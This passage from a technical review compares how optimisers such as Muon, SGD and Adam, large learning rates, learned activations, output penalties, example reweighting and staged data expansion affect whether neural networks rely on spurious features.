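Suppose two features each predict a separate output. If they are equally strong but one appears in 90% of the examples and the other in 10%, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the rare feature to a given accuracy, while Muon learns both in the same time. If both features appear in every example but one is three times as strong, gradient descent brings the strong feature to 90% of its final effect at $\eta t=0.26$ and the weak one at $2.30$, again a factor of nine. Muon takes $0.30$ and $0.90$, a factor of three, because its weights grow equally fast but a weight on the strong feature has three times the effect on the output.

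Both calculations give each feature its own output. If two features feed a single output, as a core and a spurious feature do in a linear classifier with two classes, $G$ has only one row and one singular value. Muon's step is then an ordinary gradient step rescaled to a fixed length, so the stronger feature keeps the full advantage it has under gradient descent. Any benefit against a spurious feature has to come from hidden layers, where different neurons can respond to different features.

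### Muon against a strong spurious feature

Vasudeva and colleagues tested Muon on several datasets with spurious features. In their version of Colored MNIST, colour matched the label in 99% of the training images. The images varied most along directions corresponding to colour, and less along those corresponding to digit shape. They trained a small fully connected network, using the entire training set at every step. Accuracy on the minority groups rose much sooner with Muon than with two optimisers that normalise the gradient in other ways.

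They also used MNIST-CIFAR pairs in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. A ResNet-34 trained in batches of 2,048 had better worst-group accuracy with Muon than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) throughout training. Retraining the last layer on balanced data showed that the hidden layers had also learned much more about the photographs with Muon than with SGD. An earlier experiment with Muon, in the thesis on blocking dominant directions, did not get a network to use the photographs at all. A likely reason is that the original pairs contain no minority examples.

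Muon also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD when Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a spurious sign of contradiction. But Adam, the optimiser that most people would otherwise use, matched Muon on the MNIST-CIFAR pairs and on CelebA, and beat it on MultiNLI.

The advantage may also be temporary. In the linear theory, gradient descent and Muon reach the same solution, and Muon is better only if training stops early. Similarly, in the experiments on class imbalance, Muon's lead was largest early in training. When half of the CIFAR-10 classes had 20 times as many images as the rest, accuracy on the rare classes after one pass through the data was about 20% with Muon and below 10% with the two other normalised optimisers.

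### Muon against a weak spurious feature

If Muon helps a network learn a weak feature as quickly as a strong one, it should do harm when the weak feature is spurious. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found this harm with handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so the digit's shape and the pixel both predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network on batches of 64 images, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

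At the default brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon, and its best accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher. When the two features disagreed, the SGD network ended up following the digit more often, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Muon became the better choice as Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, and also when only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel. Adam could also do worse than SGD when the pixel was faint.

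This agrees with the earlier results on Muon. Colour in Colored MNIST varies more than shape, so an optimiser that favours strong features favours the spurious one. A single pixel is a much weaker signal than a whole digit, so the same optimiser favours the digit, which protects the network. Muon can be run without information about the spurious feature, but choosing between Muon and SGD requires knowing whether that feature is stronger than the intended one. Both evaluations used information about the spurious feature. Vasudeva and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on minority groups or classes, and Dragutinović and colleagues compared the networks at their best accuracy on digits without the pixel.

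Evening out the features had a second drawback. In another of Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, a linear network was trained to translate four symbols from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD found a solution shared by all the formats, which also worked on the other 35 combinations. The simplified Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the unseen ones. SGD's bias towards simple solutions led it to this shared structure, much as early alignment led Boursier and Flammarion's networks to the correct linear rule.

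### Small batches and Muon

Muon may behave more like gradient descent when the batches are small. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, explain this by the noise in each batch's gradient. In their model, Muon moves each component of the weights by a fixed amount, and only the direction of the move depends on the gradient. If the true gradient along a component is $a$ and the batch adds random noise with standard deviation $s$, the average move is proportional to

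$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt2\,s}\right),$$

which is the chance of moving in the right direction minus the chance of moving in the wrong one. Suppose that the gradients of a strong and a weak component are 9 and 1. Without noise, Muon moves equally far along both. With $s=1$ the average moves are 1.00 and 0.68. With $s=20$ they are 0.35 and 0.04, a ratio of 8.7 to 1, which is almost that of gradient descent.

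Jacobs and Burkholz checked this by training a two-layer linear network to reproduce a matrix with five components of different sizes. With all 2,000 examples in each batch, Muon learned the five components together. With one example per batch, it learned them one after another, largest first, as gradient descent did.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches led to a lower *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that the network's weight matrices use substantially. This is consistent with a stronger preference for simple solutions. Smaller batches also lowered the effective rank of a language model with 162 million weights, but its total effective rank rose by only 0.6% when the batch size quadrupled at a fixed learning rate. None of these experiments included a spurious feature.

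If the explanation carries over to spurious features, Muon's advantage over SGD should shrink with small batches. Vasudeva and colleagues used batches of 512 or more to test spurious features. They chose large batches because earlier work had found that SGD falls further behind Adam when batches are large. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of 64, which were evidently not noisy enough to make Muon behave like SGD. Nobody appears to have varied the batch size on one dataset with a known spurious feature, which would show at what size Muon's advantage shrinks.

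### Muon and rotated inputs

A random rotation of the inputs should matter no more with Muon than with gradient descent. Li, Di and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result in *Muon Learns Facts Better* for a simplified transformer that learns facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". The answer depends on a subject (France) and a relation (capital). With 64 subjects and 16 relations, gradient descent took about twice as long to learn the subject-dependent information as the relation-dependent information, while Muon took about equally long for both. Rotating the vectors that represent the words changes neither ratio.

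Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, behaved differently. It learned both kinds of information at the same speed with some choices of coordinates, left a long gap between them with others, and learned the subjects first with one. Li and colleagues thus show that a fixed change of coordinates can reverse the order of learning, as supporters of random projection would hope. But the reversal required giving each subject its own coordinate while spreading the relations and answers over many, whereas a random rotation of all the inputs would treat subjects and relations alike.

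### Large learning rates

Raising the learning rate is an even simpler change, because it keeps the optimiser and alters only its step size. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues raised the learning rate until training became unstable and found that reliance on spurious features fell. They used two synthetic datasets, four built from standard images, and the photographs in CelebA and Waterbirds. The four included a ten-class version of the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, Colored MNIST, and Double MNIST, in which a dim digit determines the label and a brighter one beside it is spurious. Minority examples made up 2.5% of the training data in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST and 10% in the MNIST-CIFAR pairs.

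The effect appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer. How well the networks fitted their training data doesn't fully explain it, since most trained until they classified every training example correctly. Barsbey and colleagues also compared the learning rate with batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two specialised training methods. On the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, large learning rates matched or outperformed these on three measures taken together: accuracy on balanced data, use of the core feature, and how much of the network one could delete without losing accuracy.

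In their proposed mechanism, the network first relies on the spurious feature, as they expect it to at any learning rate. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it soon becomes confident in its predictions, including its wrong ones on the minority examples. The logistic loss of a wrong answer keeps growing with confidence, while that of a right answer shrinks towards zero. If 5% of the examples are in minority groups and the network relies on the spurious feature with a margin of 1, those examples account for 18% of the total loss. At a margin of 4, they account for 92%. They also come to dominate the gradient, which pushes the network away from the spurious feature.

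The experiments support this account. Across datasets, the networks that did best on balanced test data were those in which minority examples had at some point made up the largest share of a batch's loss. This is a correlation, and Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. But the explanation fits the calculation that a spurious feature stops growing at a margin of 2.9 when the minority share is 5%. A network taking small steps would approach that margin slowly and could memorise the minority examples in the meantime, while one taking large steps could overshoot it and receive a strong correction.

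The method requires no group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature, and finding the largest stable learning rate requires no minority examples in the validation data. The training data must include some minority examples, however, because if the spurious feature always matches the label, the network makes no mistakes to learn from as its confidence grows.

### Learned activation functions

Changing a network's activation function can alter its preference among features before training starts. Teney and colleagues' earlier work on networks with random weights had traced much of the bias towards simple functions to the ReLU. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced it with a function made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. They chose the heights of the points with two nested loops:

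1. Start a network from new random weights and train it with the activation function held fixed.
2. Measure the trained network's loss on validation data, adjust the points to reduce that loss, and repeat.

Fresh starting weights in every round ensure that the final function is useful in general and not just for one network.

The test of spurious features used images that each had an MNIST digit next to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training images, both halves predicted the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and it scored 10% on test images where only the photograph was informative, the same as guessing among the ten classes. Two activation functions were then learned, one with validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label and one with images in which only the digit did. Each function shifted the network towards the half that was predictive in its validation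 images, although the training images were the same.

Changing the activation function shifted the network towards the photographs only partly and temporarily. Its accuracy on them stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative, and with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

This method needs more prior knowledge than almost any other, because the validation data must already separate the core feature from the spurious one. It is still relevant to random projection because it shows that a fixed change to a network's architecture can redirect learning. However, finding that change took a long search guided by validation data that separated the two features, whereas a random matrix is chosen without any such search. On ordinary image classification, where the validation data favoured no particular feature, the search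 that started from a ReLU ended at a smooth version of it and gained very little accuracy.

### A penalty on large outputs

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy for gradient starvation, *spectral decoupling*, adds the square of the network's output $f$ to the logistic loss:

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2 .$$

Since the label is $+1$ or $-1$, $f^2$ equals the squared margin $m^2$. The logistic loss pushes the margin up with a force of $1/(1+e^m)$, and the penalty pulls it back with a force of $\lambda m$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the two forces cancel at a margin of 1.63, and raising the margin further increases the sum of the loss and the penalty.

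Suppose again that 5% of the examples contradict the spurious feature. With the penalty, a network that relies on this feature alone stops strengthening it at a margin of 1.43 instead of 2.9. The gradient for the core feature at that point is 19% of its initial value with or without the penalty. The penalty helps by roughly halving the spurious feature's lead over the core feature.

The penalty also changes the solution that training moves towards. The loss is lowest when every example has a margin of 1.63. In a linear model with one core and one spurious feature, a majority example's margin is the sum of the two features' contributions, and a minority example's margin is the core contribution minus the spurious one. These margins are equal only if the spurious feature contributes nothing.

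A large network can also equalise the margins by continuing to use the background and memorising the minority images. If there are no minority examples, nothing forces the spurious contribution to zero. The penalty also has almost no effect at the start of training, when outputs are close to zero, so the network still learns the spurious feature first. Spectral decoupling needs no group labels for training, but choosing $\lambda$ by ordinary validation accuracy may give a value that leaves the spurious feature in use.

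### Reconstructing features from the outputs

Gradient starvation concerns features that the hidden layers fail to learn. A second penalty addresses features that they have learned but the output layer ignores. Addepalli and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Reconstruction from Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ask that one be able to recover the last hidden layer from the network's outputs. In general form, the loss is

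$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\|h(x)-g(z(x))\| ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $h(x)$ holds the values in the last hidden layer, $z(x)$ holds the outputs, and $g$ is a mapping trained to reconstruct the first from the second. If the output layer ignores a feature, $g$ cannot recover it and the loss rises. The method first trains the output layer with this penalty, then freezes that layer and fine-tunes the rest of the network.

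The number of outputs limits how much they can record about the hidden layer. Suppose a network has a single output, its hidden layer contains the background with strength 3 and the bird with strength 1, and the two agree in 95% of examples. The output that allows the best linear reconstruction then gives the background almost ten times as much influence as the bird, so the penalty would reinforce the spurious feature. Two outputs can record both features, but the predicted class depends only on which output is larger, so the network could satisfy the penalty by storing the bird in their sum, without affecting any prediction. With many classes, the outputs can record more features, and the penalty is more likely to bring neglected ones into use.

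The penalty can be applied without knowing which feature is spurious, and it treats all features in the hidden layer alike. Like last-layer retraining, it depends on the hidden layers having already learned the core feature, so it cannot help if early reliance on the spurious feature prevented them from learning it.

### Up-weighting examples that the network learns slowly

A network that relies on the background learns the majority examples first, so the examples it learns slowly include most of the minority ones. Giving these slowly learned examples more weight makes the background a poorer predictor. Nguyen and colleagues use this idea to improve accuracy on ordinary test data (*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, 2024). They train a network briefly, group the examples by its outputs, add copies of those it has not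 yet learned, and start training again.

Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the data and the method finds exactly those examples. Five copies of each would raise their share to 21%. The spurious feature would then stop growing at a margin of 1.3 instead of 2.9, and the gradient left for the core feature would be 66% of its initial value instead of 19%.

Duplicating minority examples also affects the start of training. In a linear model where the spurious feature is three times as strong as the core one, the spurious feature's effect on the output initially grows 8.1 times as fast as the core feature's. With five copies of each minority example, the ratio falls to about 5. Equal growth would take about 15 copies, and with more than 19 the spurious feature would predict the wrong label. The right number of copies depends on the feature's strength and the minority share, which are unknown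 if nobody has identified the feature.

The method needs no group labels, but it assumes that examples are slow to learn because they contradict a spurious feature. Some are slow because they are mislabelled, and copying them makes the network more likely to memorise the errors. Large networks can also memorise the copied minority examples, which is why reweighting had little effect on the largest models Sagawa and colleagues tested. If the spurious feature is harder to learn than the core one, as with the faint pixel, the method may select the wrong examples altogether.

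### Starting with a balanced subset

Another approach is to keep the spurious feature from being useful early in training. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) start with a small subset in which every group is equally common, then add the remaining data in stages. For Waterbirds, a fully balanced subset could contain at most 224 images because the smallest group is so small. The background does not help predict the label in that subset, so the initial gradient for the background feature is zero on average and the network has to use the bird.

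Once training includes the other images, gradient starvation favours the core feature, because the network can already classify many of them confidently from the bird and so learns the background slowly. But the background becomes predictive again, so long training on the full data could lead the network to use it again. The small subset is also risky, because a large network can memorise 224 images before it learns what distinguishes the birds.

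This method reverses the order of learning more reliably than a random projection could, because it removes the link between the spurious feature and the label instead of randomly rescaling both features. But it requires knowing the spurious feature and having enough labelled images from every group. Last-layer retraining requires similar labels but uses the balanced data only at the end of training.
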